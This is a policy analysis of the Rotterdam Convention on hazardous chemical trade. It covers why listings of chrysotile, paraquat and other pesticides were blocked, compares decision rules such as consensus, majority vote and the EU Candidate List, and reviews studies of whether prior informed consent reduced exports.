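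The six countries that objected in 2025 disputed that the criteria were met. They said there was too little scientific evidence that the mineral harms health, and they pointed to its economic importance. The Council of the European Union replied that these arguments do not fit the Convention's criteria, under which a chemical's economic value is not a reason to keep it off the list.

The claim about the evidence also contradicts what the parties agreed in 2006, but that agreement covered only the criteria. Listing is a separate decision that needs its own consensus, so a government can accept that a chemical qualifies and still refuse to list it. It can also change its position on the science, even 19 years later. Kazakhstan, one of the six, also proposed dropping any item still unresolved after three ordinary meetings, which could have removed chrysotile from the agenda. It withdrew the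 proposal after many parties opposed it.

### Paraquat

Paraquat has reached the conference by both routes. The older proposal covers certain paraquat dichloride products as severely hazardous formulations. The parties agreed that these met the criteria, but failed to list them in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025. The newer proposal covers paraquat as a pesticide, whatever the product. It is based on national bans and restrictions that the committee accepted in September 2022, and it first reached the conference in 2025.

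Argentina rejected the evidence for the older proposal, saying that people had used the product incorrectly. In the debate on the newer one, Uruguay and Paraguay asked for a risk assessment based on good agricultural practice, and the EU answered that this was outside the Convention's purpose. The treaty's criteria support the EU, because they direct the committee to consider the prevailing conditions in the country that acted. Those conditions could include farmers spraying without gloves because no shop sells them.

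CropLife criticized the newer proposal on other grounds, arguing that Malaysia had acted against paraquat without a risk evaluation and that Mozambique had relied on a "tier-one" assessment, the simplest kind. The committee had nevertheless found that the notifications met the criteria.

The objecting states also said that farmers had no viable alternative, so a listing would endanger food supplies and rural livelihoods. Campaign groups replied that 72 countries had banned paraquat without any proven effect on farm production. That may only mean that nobody has measured the effect carefully, so switching may still have harmed farmers in those countries. But a ban is much stricter than a listing, so if the bans caused no serious losses, a listing would be unlikely to.

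### Do producers block the list?

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's analysis of the conference attributes the remaining objections almost entirely to countries that produce the chemicals. This explanation fits chrysotile, which Russia and Kazakhstan both mine, better than it fits the pesticides. The Council of the European Union says the states that blocked the pesticide listings use these chemicals in agriculture and fear higher costs for their farmers. China makes and exports paraquat, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name it among the countries that spoke against the listing, which included Guatemala and Ecuador. The EU regretted the failure of all eight listings, even though its own firms export large quantities of pesticides banned in the EU.

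Few of the objectors oppose listings in general. Iran supported listing paraquat and chlorpyrifos but objected to iprodione, acetochlor and methyl bromide. Belarus also supported listing paraquat but opposed chlorpyrifos and chrysotile. Chile opposed listing iprodione and supported the paraquat formulations. These choices suggest that governments consider their own economic interest in each chemical, which may come from mining, manufacturing or farming. The cases of fenthion and carbosulfan also show that countries that use a chemical can block its listing for years, even when producers are not the main obstacle.

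### Certification bodies and the FAO code

Argentina, Guatemala, Paraguay and Venezuela accept that a listing isn't a ban, but they object that private certification bodies, which set the standards many food buyers require, treat it as one. Farmers who use a pesticide these bodies ban can't certify their produce, so they lose access to some markets. These governments call this an indirect trade barrier that no state has voted for. Many parties add that a listing makes a pesticide a target for attack, which affects its price and availability.

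International guidelines give this argument some support. Guidelines to the FAO's code of conduct on pesticides classify a pesticide in Annex III as "highly hazardous". The Global Framework on Chemicals, an international agreement, aims to end the use of highly hazardous pesticides in agriculture by 2035. The Democratic Republic of the Congo did not oppose the acetochlor listing but told the conference that the FAO and WHO were in practice "committed to banning products" on the list.

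Brazil supported listing paraquat and chlorpyrifos, but wanted the conference to deal with these consequences. It proposed asking the FAO and WHO to ensure that a listing no longer counted towards the "highly hazardous" classification, which certification bodies use to ban pesticides. The EU replied that the conference can't dictate to other organisations and suggested that parties talk to the certification bodies instead. The conference invited a joint FAO and WHO expert meeting to discuss the classification, and asked the secretariat to collect information on how the Convention affects farming quality standards.

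Observers at the conference disputed the argument about certification. They reported that the major certification bodies had already classed the blocked chemicals as hazardous, and Solidar Suisse, a Swiss campaign group, called the argument false. If the observers are right, governments that keep a pesticide off the list do little to protect their farmers from certification bodies. This reply does not address the complaint about the FAO guidelines, because under those guidelines the listing itself triggers the classification.

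Certification explains only part of the stall, though. It has little to do with asbestos or mercury, which the conference considered as industrial chemicals. It also doesn't explain why Argentina and Paraguay allowed carbosulfan to be listed, since the same guidelines apply to every pesticide in Annex III. Fear of certification bodies probably matters most when a country's farmers still depend on the pesticide.

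### Overlap with other treaties

Three of the deferred chemicals also come under other treaties: chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention, mercury under the Minamata Convention, and methyl bromide, which damages the ozone layer, under the Montreal Protocol. Some delegates said these treaties' own trade rules were sufficient and a second set might interfere with them. The Montreal Protocol still allows methyl bromide for fumigating goods in quarantine and before shipment, and some delegates feared that a listing would disrupt this use.

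Chlorpyrifos is the most awkward case, because its Rotterdam listing failed only days after the Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate it. Supporters argued that the Stockholm decision made a listing more useful. The decision's temporary exemptions mean some trade will continue, and a listing would tell importing countries about it.

Past practice also counts against the argument from overlap. In 2022, the Rotterdam parties listed the flame retardant decabromodiphenyl ether and the industrial chemical PFOA, although the Stockholm Convention already covered both. In 2025, the contact group on mercury agreed on text to keep a listing consistent with the Minamata Convention's trade rules, but could not agree on the listing itself.

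Exemptions may explain why chlorpyrifos was listed under the stricter treaty, the Stockholm Convention. Governments that wanted to keep using it could ask for exemptions before they accepted the general ban. A listing in Annex III of the Rotterdam Convention imposes no ban, so there are no exemptions to negotiate. A government that fears the commercial effects of a Rotterdam listing therefore has less to bargain for and more reason to object.

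Action under a stricter treaty can also make a later Rotterdam listing harder. When the committee considered Switzerland's ban on the pesticide dicofol in 2025, the Stockholm Convention had already marked dicofol for elimination. Members concluded that the Swiss ban wouldn't reduce use further and that there was no evidence of continuing trade. Switzerland replied that illegal trade might still be going on. A US observer answered that the Rotterdam Convention deals only with legal trade, and the committee set the notification aside. However, PAN UK pointed out that trade may still be legal in the countries that have not accepted the Stockholm decision on dicofol.

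### Weak evidence or weak governments

Objectors said that iprodione, mercury, methyl bromide, chlorpyrifos and paraquat did not meet the criteria. Brazil complained more broadly that the committee keeps recommending chemicals based on national decisions that "clearly lack in quality".

The committee does not approve every notification it receives. At its meeting a few months later, it set aside notifications from Chile and Peru on dicofol because those governments had not carried out a risk evaluation. It even rejected the EU's notification on fipronil. The pesticide's approval had expired after the applicant failed to supply information on the risk to bees, and members did not count that as a risk evaluation. The committee's standards are lower than those a national regulator would use to approve a new pesticide, as the treaty's negotiators intended.

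Doubts about the evidence cannot explain why the listings of acetochlor, chrysotile and the paraquat formulations stalled, because the conference had agreed that all three met the criteria. The doubts about the other five may be sincere, but the dispute over chlorpyrifos gives reason to question that, because some opponents called for experts to consider chlorpyrifos after the expert committee had already done so and recommended listing it.

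Brazil proposed fixing this with a new permanent committee that would help governments strengthen their notifications before the Chemical Review Committee saw them. Campaigners objected that it would raise the technical requirements, making it harder for poorer countries to take part. The Council of the European Union says that the "vast majority" of parties rejected the proposal. That is hard to reconcile with Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports that Zambia supported it on behalf of the African region and several Latin American countries welcomed it as a starting point. Many governments without large laboratories evidently wanted more help, even if they did not want another committee's approval to be required.

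### Who pays for the alternatives

Kenya, Malawi and Iran said they could not support listing acetochlor until viable alternatives were available, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked for cheaper ones. The Rotterdam Convention can offer them little help. Its entire budget for 2026 and 2027 is about $9 million, and its drafters created no fund to help countries replace a chemical because it doesn't require any country to give one up. The Stockholm Convention, by contrast, can draw on the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. A group of African countries proposed amending the Rotterdam Convention's article on technical assistance, but the EU and Saudi Arabia opposed this. The EU argued that the parties had already taken effective decisions on assistance.

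Supporters of the listing can answer, correctly as a matter of law, that Kenya may list acetochlor, consent to every shipment and leave its farmers' costs unchanged. But if a listing makes suppliers withdraw or certification bodies reject crops, farmers will need a substitute even without a government ban, and neither the suppliers nor the certification bodies will pay for it. The concern about money therefore depends on whether listings have these commercial effects. If they do, poorer countries have a reasonable case for asking for help first.

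### If a listing only informs

Supporters repeatedly tell the conference that a listing is not a ban, and many opponents agree but still object to its commercial effects. One observer quoted by Earth Negotiations Bulletin called this "a vicious loop" in which opponents claim damage to trade that they can't systematically prove, while supporters say a listing only exchanges information, even though that information is already on the internet.

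The observer's second point is a problem for the supporters. If a listing only provided information, they would lose little when one failed, because the committee could publish its guidance document anyway. A listing matters because every importing government is then asked for a decision, which exporting states must enforce. Those duties can reduce trade even though the treaty bans nothing. Official descriptions of the list may also discourage buyers. When the BRS Secretariat announced the committee's recommendation on methyl parathion, it called Annex III a "global watchlist", which a cautious buyer could easily take as a reason to avoid the product.

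Opponents of a listing lack evidence about its effects partly because they block it. As long as a chemical stays off the list, nobody can observe how listing would affect its price or sales. The listings of carbosulfan and fenthion may provide some evidence before the parties meet in April 2027 to consider methyl parathion and the eight chemicals deferred from 2025.

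## Would a different decision rule produce a better list?

Under consensus, a listing passes only if no party formally objects, which is a demanding test when there are many parties. Suppose each of the Rotterdam Convention's 167 parties has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a chemical, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99 to the power of 167, or about 19 per cent. If each party's chance of objecting rises to 2 per cent, the chance that the listing passes falls to about 3 per cent.

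A three-fourths majority is much easier to reach. If all 167 parties voted, blocking a listing would take 42 objections. Even if each party had a 20 per cent chance of objecting, the listing would pass more than nine times in ten.

These figures are only an illustration, because real objections are not independent. The conference listed one of seven candidates in 2023 and two of ten in 2025, and it is a coincidence that these results are close to the calculated 19 per cent. In the calculation, six or more parties would object to the same chemical less than 1 per cent of the time, but in 2025 six or more objected to five of the ten candidates. Governments with similar farms or industries tend to object together, and some object repeatedly. Argentina or Russia opposed all eight chemicals that failed in 2025. A government can also stay silent if it knows another will object, so the number of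 objectors may understate the opposition.

Consensus would be easier to defend if more discussion persuaded the objecting governments. The number of objectors at three conferences shows that this happened for only some chemicals (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 8 May 2019*, 2019; *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023*, 2023; and its reports on 2025).

| Chemical | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
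| Fenthion formulations | 4 | 2 | 0 (listed) |
| Carbosulfan | 2 | 2 | 0 (listed) |
| Acetochlor | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Paraquat dichloride formulations | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Chrysotile asbestos | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Opposition to listing acetochlor and paraquat grew while the parties waited. Ecuador spoke in favour of listing the paraquat formulations in 2019 and against it in 2025.

The treaty requires consensus to amend Annex III. The parties have never agreed on a voting rule for other matters of substance, and SPREP notes that only procedural matters go to a majority vote. But as a last resort, the treaty lets three-fourths of the parties present and voting amend the Convention or add a new annex. On paper, it is therefore easier to change the Convention than to add a pesticide to its list. Reformers relied on this provision in 2019 and again in 2023.

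### The compliance vote of 2019

Article 17 required the parties to set up procedures for handling countries that break the rules. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 April* (2019), the matter had been on the agenda for 15 years, and a single party, Iran, was about to block consensus again. Iran rejected both the text negotiated in 2015 and a package deal from the same year.

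Switzerland and its allies proposed putting the procedures in a new annex, Annex VII, which any party could opt out of. Iran and Russia opposed this too, so Switzerland called for a vote. The conference adopted the annex by 120 votes to 6.

Several governments objected to how the vote was held. Brazil and Russia complained that the conference had not yet approved delegates' credentials, and others said they had not had time to consult their capitals. Argentina worried that only some parties would comply. In practice the annex has wide reach. According to Rotterdam Convention records, it entered into force for every party that had not sent a notice of non-acceptance within a year.

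The vote showed that a large majority could overrule one determined objector. But the compliance committee was an easier test than a second list of chemicals, because it threatened nobody's exports and supporters had stressed that it would offer technical help and not punish anyone.

### A second list for blocked chemicals

Switzerland, Australia and Mali proposed the second list, Annex VIII, in October 2022. Mali later withdrew and others joined, which left 14 sponsors, according to Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments*. PAN UK's *Proposal to amend the Rotterdam Convention*, a brochure with the sponsors' case, explains how the list would have worked:

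1. The Chemical Review Committee recommends a chemical, but the conference can't agree to add it to Annex III.
2. A government that has ratified the amendment proposes the chemical for Annex VIII.
3. The ratifying governments try to reach consensus. If they fail, three-fourths of them can list the chemical.
4. Exporters in ratifying countries then need the importing country's explicit consent before they ship it.

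The last step is stricter than the procedure for Annex III, under which exports can often continue if the importing country doesn't reply. Under Annex VIII, exporters could not have shipped the chemical without a reply. The chemical would also have stayed on the conference's agenda, and a later listing in Annex III would have replaced the one in Annex VIII.

The amendment would have bound only the governments that ratified it, and would have taken effect 90 days after three-fourths of the parties had done so. If an exporting country had ratified it and the importing country hadn't, the exporter would still have needed explicit consent. If only the importing country had ratified it, that country would have received the guidance document, but the exporting country would not have had to wait for its answer.

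The proposal therefore depended on exporting countries choosing to join. According to Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency*, India made 24,000 tonnes of chlorpyrifos in 2021 and exported half of it. If Annex VIII had listed chlorpyrifos and India had stayed out, Indian firms could have kept exporting it without needing consent under the treaty. Importing countries could have stopped the shipments only through their own laws.

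Supporters argued that a small group of governments had turned consensus into a veto. *Call for all Parties to support the proposed amendment*, an open letter from the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), made the same argument and added that the amendment would keep consensus for Annex III. Governments could share information about blocked chemicals if they wanted to, and the rest could carry on as before. Three UN special rapporteurs also backed the proposal.

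Opponents said two lists with different rules would be too confusing to apply. China argued that the proposal in effect amended Annex III and therefore required consensus rather than a vote. Russia and Saudi Arabia said the sponsors had changed the text so much that they had to resubmit it six months before a conference. Many governments also said the parties had not exhausted every effort at consensus, since this was the first conference to consider the proposal. Supporters replied that discussions about the Convention's effectiveness had begun years earlier.

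The objection about confusion has some merit. A customs officer would have needed to know which list a chemical was on and whether the other country had ratified the amendment. The procedural objections are harder to assess, because they came largely from governments that also opposed what the amendment would do. But the complaint about timing was reasonable, because the sponsors presented the final version on 11 May, the day before the vote.

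On 12 May 2023, Nigeria asked for a vote. The conference's president ruled that it could go ahead, and Russia appealed twice. In secret ballots of 141 parties, 90 and then 95 supported the president. In a third secret ballot, 92 of the 132 parties voting (about 70 per cent) supported the amendment, which needed 99 votes to pass.

India said afterwards that the 40 countries that voted against represented more than half of the world's population. The ballot was secret, so nobody could check which countries they were. But China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil had all asked for a postponement, so the claim is plausible if they also voted no. The claim illustrates a weakness of the three-fourths rule, which gives the Maldives the same vote as India.

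No chemical at that conference had drawn more than seven objectors, so most of the 40 governments that voted no had not publicly objected to any listing. Japan and Malaysia both supported listing chrysotile asbestos in 2019 but wanted to defer Annex VIII in 2023. Some governments may have disliked the procedure, and others probably wanted to keep a veto in case a chemical important to them came up later. A majority rule would therefore be much harder to adopt than the number of objectors to each chemical suggests, even though most of the blocked chemicals would probably pass under it.

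### The proposals of 2025

Three proposals reached the next conference, and none of them would have let a majority list a chemical. Brazil proposed a new permanent committee and the EU suggested talks with certification bodies, both to address the objectors' concerns without changing the decision rule.

Kazakhstan wanted to drop a chemical from the agenda after three failures, but would have let a government bring it back with updated national decisions and new data. Its delegate said the limit would save time and keep the process scientifically relevant, according to the conference's draft report (Rotterdam Convention, 2025). The EU had decided beforehand to oppose any such change (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2025/860*, 2025).

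The history of carbosulfan is a good reason to reject Kazakhstan's rule. The proposal to list it failed at four conferences in a row and passed at the fifth, so the rule would have removed it from the agenda too early. The rule would also have rewarded obstruction by letting a government get rid of a proposal by objecting three times.

Some delegates, supported by several others, suggested that the conference should be able to vote on a chemical after three failed attempts to list it by consensus. Governments would still have an incentive to negotiate, since one that refused to compromise would eventually risk losing a vote. Acetochlor, chrysotile asbestos and the paraquat formulations have all failed often enough to qualify. But the treaty requires consensus to add chemicals to Annex III, so the parties would first have to amend the treaty, which takes the same majority that the proposed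 Annex VIII failed to win.

The decision the conference finally adopted left the rule unchanged. It asks the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat to train committee members online, translate the committee's handbook and provide interpretation at its meetings in six languages, if money is available. The parties also put off until 2027 the question of voting on other matters of substance.

### A regulator's list in the EU

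No single government can block an addition to the EU's Candidate List of substances of very high concern. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) maintains the list under REACH, the EU's chemicals law. A substance can qualify if it causes cancer, damages genes or harms reproduction, if it persists in the environment and builds up in living things, or if it raises an equivalent level of concern, as some hormone disruptors do.

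A member state proposes a substance, or ECHA does so at the European Commission's request. ECHA then publishes the proposal and invites comments. If nobody comments on whether the substance meets the criteria, ECHA adds it to the list. Otherwise the case goes to a committee of experts appointed by the member states, which has 30 days to reach unanimous agreement.

This resembles the Rotterdam rule, except that a dissenting committee member can't block a listing. If the members disagree, the Commission prepares a proposal and representatives of national governments vote on it by qualified majority. This can be slow. In December 2014, the committee failed to agree that the hormonal effects of four phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, made them a very high concern for human health. In July 2017, the Commission decided that they did. All four were already on the list because they harm reproduction.

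Once ECHA lists a substance, suppliers have to tell their customers about it. If a product such as a cable or a raincoat contains more than 0.1 per cent of the substance by weight, the supplier must give business customers enough information to use the product safely, including at least the substance's name. Consumers get this information only if they ask, and the supplier must answer free of charge within 45 days. Anyone who sells the substance itself must provide a safety data sheet.

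None of this forbids the product. But the list is called a candidate list because the EU may later require authorisation for a substance on it, which means firms would need permission to use it after a set date. Some governments fear that a Rotterdam listing is the first step towards a ban, and that fear would be justified for the candidate list. The candidate list still grew from 15 entries in 2008 to about 250 by mid-2025, while Annex III has 56. The two lists have different purposes, so their lengths don't show which is better, but the candidate list's growth shows that a body can keep adding hazardous substances when industry has reason to resist.

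The EU's method would be difficult to copy under the Rotterdam Convention. EU member states accept being outvoted because they belong to a union with common laws and courts. The nearest equivalent would be to let the convention's Chemical Review Committee make the final decision. It already has the expertise, but governments would then have more reason to fight over who sits on it, as Russia and Belarus did in 2025.

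### Four rules compared

Under a fourth rule, one country's ban can trigger duties for its own exporters without an international decision, as it does with export notifications under the Convention. The EU goes further and requires the importing country's explicit consent for some chemicals that the parties have not listed. Its delegate told the 2025 conference that this worked well for chlorpyrifos and iprodione, though the EU was judging its own system.

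| Rule | Speed | False listings | Capture by exporters | Do recipients act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Slowest; can take decades | Fewest | Easiest, since one government is enough | All importing parties must decide, but many don't reply |
| Three-fourths majority with opt-in | One conference, once the amendment is in force | Few | Hard to block a listing, easy to stay out | No shipment without a reply, if the exporting country has joined |
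| Expert body or regulator | Months, or years if disputed | Some, which a court or review can correct | Possible through lobbying or appointments | Depends on whether buyers read the information and can use it |
| One country's action | Immediate for that country's exports | Most | Other countries can't block it, but their firms can take over the trade | Weak with notice alone, stronger with explicit consent |

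The difference in speed can be large. Brazil's ban on methyl parathion could trigger notices for Brazilian exports as soon as it took effect, more than 11 years before the conference will consider a worldwide listing.

Exporters can influence any of these rules, but in different ways. Under consensus, a producer needs one friendly government among 167 to block a listing. Under a majority rule with opt-in, it needs its own government to stay out, which protects only that country's firms. A rule based on one country's action has a similar gap. If the EU requires consent for a pesticide and India doesn't, a buyer can order from India.

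A good rule also has to leave the importing country with a decision that someone will carry out. Consensus helps because a listing binds exporting countries that might have stayed out of a second list. But many governments are behind with their import responses, so agreement in Geneva does not guarantee a national decision. Explicit consent protects a small ministry better, because a shipment cannot go ahead if nobody has answered the form. The Candidate List instead informs firms and consumers, who may not know what to do with the name of a chemical. It also covers sales within the EU, so it does little for importing countries elsewhere.

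The main argument for consensus is that it helps keep chemicals off the list that don't belong there. In 2019 CropLife claimed that one of the notifications behind the acetochlor proposal, from countries in the Sahel, relied on a master's student's research project and lacked reliable exposure data. Norway replied that those countries had properly used evidence from elsewhere to show a high risk to groundwater. A majority could overrule an objection like CropLife's even if it were correct. Mistakes would be more common still if one country's action were enough to trigger a listing, because a ban that makes sense for one country's soil or crops may be irrelevant to another's. Recipients might also miss important notices if they received too many.

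How much caution is sensible depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A mistaken ban takes a useful product away from farmers, while a mistaken listing mainly creates paperwork, and each importing government can still accept the chemical. Leaving out a dangerous chemical can mean that a ministry never learns what its farmers are handling. A high threshold makes more sense if listings do serious commercial damage, as some objectors claim, but three-fourths is already high. For a list used only to inform importers and seek their consent, consensus gives too much weight to the less harmful mistake. A three-fourths rule would probably produce a better list, and requiring explicit consent for exports of chemicals banned in the exporting country could protect some importers while the parties argue about the rule.

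## Has prior informed consent changed the trade in hazardous chemicals?

Prior informed consent has probably reduced exports of hazardous chemicals from rich countries to poorer ones slightly. The best available estimate is a fall of about 7 per cent, but it is unclear how much of that the notices caused. Trade records also show large shipments to countries that had refused the chemical, although many of those may have been legal. Nobody appears to have measured whether the treaty prevents poisonings.

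The Rotterdam Convention does not explicitly aim to cut trade, as *The effectiveness of global chemicals treaties* (Selin, 2023) points out. A ministry that reads the guidance document on a pesticide, agrees to import it and requires sprayers to wear gloves has used the procedure as intended, even if the country imports as much as before. Trade can also fall without any benefit to health, for example if farmers switch to another pesticide that is just as toxic. Informed decisions, less trade and less harm therefore each need separate evidence.

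### Exports before and after ratification

The most careful study of trade, Núñez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso's *Are International Environmental Policies Effective* (2018), examined shipments among 88 countries from 1995 to 2012. That period includes the Rotterdam Convention's first ratifications in 1999 and its entry into force in 2004. For chemicals under the convention, the study used 209,951 observations, each giving the tonnes of a product that one country shipped to another in one year.

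They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. Germany ratified the Convention in 2001, and the United States never has. Suppose German exports of a listed chemical to Egypt fell by 15 per cent after 2001, while American exports fell by 8 per cent. They would assume that German exports would have fallen by 8 per cent anyway, and attribute only the other 7 percentage points to ratification.

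The economists made this comparison with a gravity model, the standard model of trade, in which countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. They gave every combination of exporter, importer and product its own baseline, so that long-standing trade between two countries would not distort the result. They also included terms for each exporter and importer that change every five years, to account for gradual changes in a country's politics, industry and environmental law.

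When an OECD country ratified the Rotterdam Convention, its shipments of the listed chemicals to countries outside the OECD fell by about 7 per cent relative to the comparison group. The standard error implies a 95 per cent range from less than 1 per cent to about 13 per cent, so the real effect could be close to zero. The estimate rose slightly when the analysis also accounted for countries that did not trade a product at all.

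The effect seems to have grown over time. Year-by-year estimates show a fall in shipments of about 10 per cent in 2004 and 38 per cent in 2011. Shipments were higher than expected in 2001, and the economists suggest that firms were hurrying to sell before their governments ratified. Shipments to Africa fell by about 12 per cent when the exporter ratified, but those to developing countries in Asia showed no clear effect.

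### Did the notices cause the fall?

The study measures the effect of ratifying a treaty, but a government that ratifies may also pass a new chemicals law, train customs officers or discourage its firms from selling products it has banned at home. Selin also mentions the growing influence of private agricultural standards, which could reduce demand for the same chemicals. The five-year terms in the model capture such changes only if they happen slowly. If a government tightened several rules in the year it ratified, the model's estimate of the treaty's effect would include the effects of those rules.

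Another difficulty is that the 7 per cent fall is for shipments from a country that had ratified the treaty to one that had not. Núñez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso say the fall occurs because having to ask for consent discourages exporters. But an importing country outside the treaty has no import response for exporters to obey, so prior informed consent in the treaty's sense can't explain the fall. The model has separate terms for pairs in which both countries had ratified. For developing countries as a whole, these terms suggest a further fall, but they are too imprecise to rule out no further effect.

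Notification might still explain it, because some exporting governments notify countries outside the treaty. *Standard Operating Procedure for the PIC Content Management* (Zenié, Garbin and del Río Martín, 2013) describes the EU database that handled export notices at the time, which contained 214 importing authorities, 89 of them in non-parties. A European exporter therefore faced much the same notification procedure whether or not its customer's government had ratified the treaty. However, the trade study does not compare exporters that notified non-parties with those that didn't, so it can't test this explanation.

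The large estimates for later years also rest on few countries. By 2011 only seven non-OECD countries in the sample had not ratified, including Algeria, Bangladesh, Egypt and Indonesia. The only OECD exporters left for comparison were Iceland, Turkey and the United States. If American exports to Egypt rose for some unrelated reason, the treaty could appear to have reduced European exports.

The treaty could even increase American sales. *Pesticides and environmental injustice in the USA* reports that the United States has in recent years exported alachlor, carbofuran and phorate, all listed in Annex III. If an Egyptian importer moves a five-tonne order from a German supplier to an American one, German exports fall by five tonnes and American exports rise by five. The gap between them changes by ten tonnes, although Egypt receives as much as before. Some of the estimated effect of ratification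 could therefore be trade that moved to other suppliers. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, expects an EU export ban to cause the same kind of shift.

The economists tested whether trade was already falling before countries ratified. They repeated their analysis as if each country had ratified between one and five years earlier than it did. Most of the false dates showed no fall, but there was weak evidence of one for the date three years early. The economists think firms were anticipating ratification, but it could equally mean that governments tended to ratify once their firms were already giving up the trade.

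Many finished pesticide products share one customs code, so a customs record may not show which listed chemical a shipment contained. Three pesticides that the parties listed in 2011 did not yet have their own codes. These problems make it hard to say which products account for the fall, but they don't obviously exaggerate it.

Overall, the evidence suggests that exports from ratifying countries more likely than not fell somewhat. There is much weaker evidence that importing countries received less of these chemicals in total, or that warnings caused any such decline.

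### Consent compared with a ban

Núñez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso ran the same analysis on the Stockholm Convention, which bans or restricts long-lasting pollutants. They report that shipments from OECD countries fell by around 16 per cent when the importing country ratified, more than double the effect of the Rotterdam Convention. They had expected the stricter treaty to have the larger effect.

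The comparison between those two numbers is less clear than it looks. The model's results are in logarithms and have to be converted into percentages, which was done only for the Rotterdam figure. The same conversion turns the Stockholm coefficient of −0.157 into a fall of 14.5 per cent.

| | Rotterdam Convention | Stockholm Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule on trade | Information and consent | Ban or restriction |
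| Country whose ratification had the effect | Exporter | Importer |
| Estimated fall in shipments from OECD to non-OECD countries | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Approximate 95 per cent range | 0.3% to 13% | 0.1% to 27% |
| Result when all the chemicals are added together | Fall of 15.7% | No statistically clear effect |

The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the study does not show that the ban reduced trade more than consent did. The estimates also measure different events, since one follows ratification by the seller's country and the other by the buyer's. Several pesticides, including aldrin, DDT and chlordane, come under both treaties, which makes the treaties' effects hard to separate.

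A ban still plausibly reduces trade more than a notice does, but a strict rule doesn't guarantee a result. The two economists modelled their study on a 2014 one by Kellenberg and Levinson, which covered 117 countries and found that the Basel Convention and its ban on waste exports had almost no effect on shipments from developed to developing countries. The ban was not yet in force during the years Kellenberg and Levinson studied, but Basel's consent rule, which is stricter than Rotterdam's, was.

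### Shipments to countries that had refused

If importing countries' decisions control trade, shipments should stop after a refusal. Hongyan Zou, Zhanyun Wang and two colleagues tested this in a 2023 study in *Nature Sustainability*. They used the UN Comtrade database to track trade in 46 listed chemicals from 2004 to 2019. According to Selin, they counted trade as illegal if both countries were parties to the Rotterdam Convention and the importing country had already answered "no consent".

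In *Continuing Large-Scale Global Trade and Illegal Trade of Highly Hazardous Chemicals*, a conference poster on the study, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2024) put total trade in the 46 chemicals at 64.5 million tonnes and classed 25.7 million tonnes of it, or 40 per cent, as illegal. Countries in Europe, South and Southeast Asia and the Middle East were the most frequent offenders, and the number of violations seemed to be rising.

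But two chemicals account for nearly all the tonnage. *Global regulations disregarded*, a press release from Empa, the Swiss research institute where Wang works, lists 55.3 million tonnes of ethylene dichloride, a solvent used to make the plastic PVC. It lists another 6.3 million tonnes of a chemical used as a disinfectant, a pesticide and an ingredient in other products, evidently ethylene oxide. The other chemicals totalled 2.9 million tonnes. Even if all of that had been illegal, the two big chemicals would still make up 22.8 million of the 25.7 million tonnes of illegal trade, or almost 90 per cent.

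Annex III lists both chemicals as pesticides, so a country that refuses ethylene dichloride as a pesticide can still lawfully import it to make PVC. The pure chemical has the same customs code for either use. If the researchers counted shipments to plastics factories as violations, most of the trade they call illegal was allowed under the treaty.

The study's other assumptions could make its total too high or too low. When exporters and importers reported different amounts for the same trade, as they often do, the researchers used the higher figure. When only one country had reported, they assumed its figure was correct. Both choices can inflate the total. But the researchers also removed records that looked like errors, and no official database includes smuggled or deliberately mislabelled chemicals. They did not count American exports as illegal trade, because the United States is not a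 party. They describe the result as a minimum.

The smaller quantities are harder to explain away. The researchers found continuing trade in aldrin, dieldrin, chlordane and heptachlor, old pesticides that the Stockholm Convention has targeted since 2004. Some shipments may be errors in the records, since aldrin, chlordane and heptachlor share a customs code. Others probably did reach countries that had refused them. According to Wang, governments miss this even though the data are public because the environment ministry usually handles the Convention, while the customs authority supervises trade. If the ministry doesn't tell customs about a refusal, the shipment can still get through. Many developing countries also lack the staff to monitor chemical imports.

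Selin highlights a more hopeful result from the same study, which is that trade fell for more than 70 per cent of the chemicals, even though ethylene dichloride increased the total tonnage. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that the Convention was helping. But several governments had acted against most of these chemicals before they were listed, so the trade would probably have declined without a treaty. A fairer test would compare them with equally hazardous chemicals that were never listed.

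### What a listing does to sales

Governments that block listings say a listing damages trade. The study of ratification compares countries before and after they joined the treaty, so it can't settle whether this is true. To test the claim, researchers would have to track a chemical's price and sales before and after its listing, along with those of similar chemicals that stayed off the list.

The Rotterdam Convention's web page *Información sobre los efectos de la inclusión de los productos químicos* names two official studies of the effects of listing. The secretariat produced one in March 2017, and the European Commission submitted the other in February 2018. The studies did not end the dispute, and in 2023 the conference was still urging governments and observers to send information about the direct and indirect effects of listing on trade, including the costs of doing nothing.

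*Unblocking the Rotterdam Convention* (2023), a briefing for delegates by the campaign group PAN UK, states that there is no evidence of an impact on trade and that private certification schemes usually act before the conference does.

This argument is stronger for the trade in crops, which certification affects, than for sales of the pesticides themselves. If the 7 per cent is proof that the Convention works, then consent can reduce manufacturers' sales. That may be good for public health, but it gives some support to the objectors' claim about pesticide sales. It does not show that farmers lose money, because the study contains no data on crop exports, farm costs or the price of alternatives.

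### Europe's exports and notices

EU exports of hazardous pesticides grew in 2024 despite notification rules stricter than the treaty's. EU companies exported about 232,000 tonnes of pesticides covered by those rules, up 34 per cent from about 173,000 tonnes in 2023, according to ECHA data published by Teknoscienze. Exports had fallen in the two previous years. Chlorate accounted for about a quarter of the increase.

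The campaign groups' figure for 2024 is lower because it covers only planned exports of banned pesticides, while ECHA's figure covers actual exports and includes pesticides that the EU severely restricts but has not banned.

The EU's overall trade in hazardous chemicals fell in 2024, but this is weak evidence about the pesticide trade. EU Chemicals Platform's *ECHA observes a fall in hazardous chemicals trade in 2024* (2025) attributes the decline mainly to substances containing benzene. Exports of the other controlled chemicals rose by 7 per cent, to about 1.1 million tonnes.

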